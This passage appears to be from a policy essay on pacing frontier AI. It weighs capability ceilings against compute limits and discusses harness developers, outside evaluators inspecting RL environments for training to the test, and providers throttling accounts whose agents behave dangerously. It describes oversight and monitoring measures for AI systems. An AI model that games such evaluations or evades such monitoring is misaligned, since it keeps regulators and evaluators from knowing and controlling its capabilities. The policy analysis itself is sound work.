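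A rule could require companies to test each major version of their own harnesses, but it could not reach the harnesses that people run with open weights. When a customer's harness calls a model on a company's servers, the company can't see the harness's code, but it can see the requests and how many tokens they use, so it can slow or refuse an account whose agents behave dangerously.

The developer doesn't control most of the digital environment either, and a pacing rule shouldn't cover every hospital that reorganises its records.

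### A combination that would meet the objection

The objection that progress would move to harnesses and tools is decisive against a limit on loss or training compute alone. It is much weaker against a ceiling on capability, if models are tested with a generous token budget and a good harness, and the ceiling includes a margin for later gains. Harness developers would then be using up a margin the government had already allowed for, so it would not have to detect their work, which it mostly can't do anyway.

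Other measures would support the ceiling. Companies could report pretraining loss to evaluators before RL begins, as an early warning. A waiting period would give testers time with each new model before it starts to speed up research. Companies would resubmit their models for testing every six months and whenever they released a major new harness. Training compute would still help officials decide which companies to visit, if they counted each company's total and not only its largest run.

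Such a limit would require a permanent outside presence in a few companies. Evaluators would need to run unreleased models, read loss figures that rivals would want, and inspect RL environments to see whether developers were training for the test. They would also need enough computing power to find out what a model can do. Few organisations have both the skill and the trust of both sides. Participants in the ChinaTalk discussion were already talking about METR's "monopoly on trust" in September.

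Watching how customers use AI would be more intrusive, because the records include private work by people who have nothing to do with frontier research. Companies already monitor for abuse, and evaluators could check that this monitoring works without reading ordinary conversations. Licensing every harness would be even more intrusive, and would achieve little if a good harness only provides capabilities a few months before new models would. To spare the public this scrutiny, a government could leave independent harness developers alone and set the ceiling lower, but everyone would then wait longer for more capable models.
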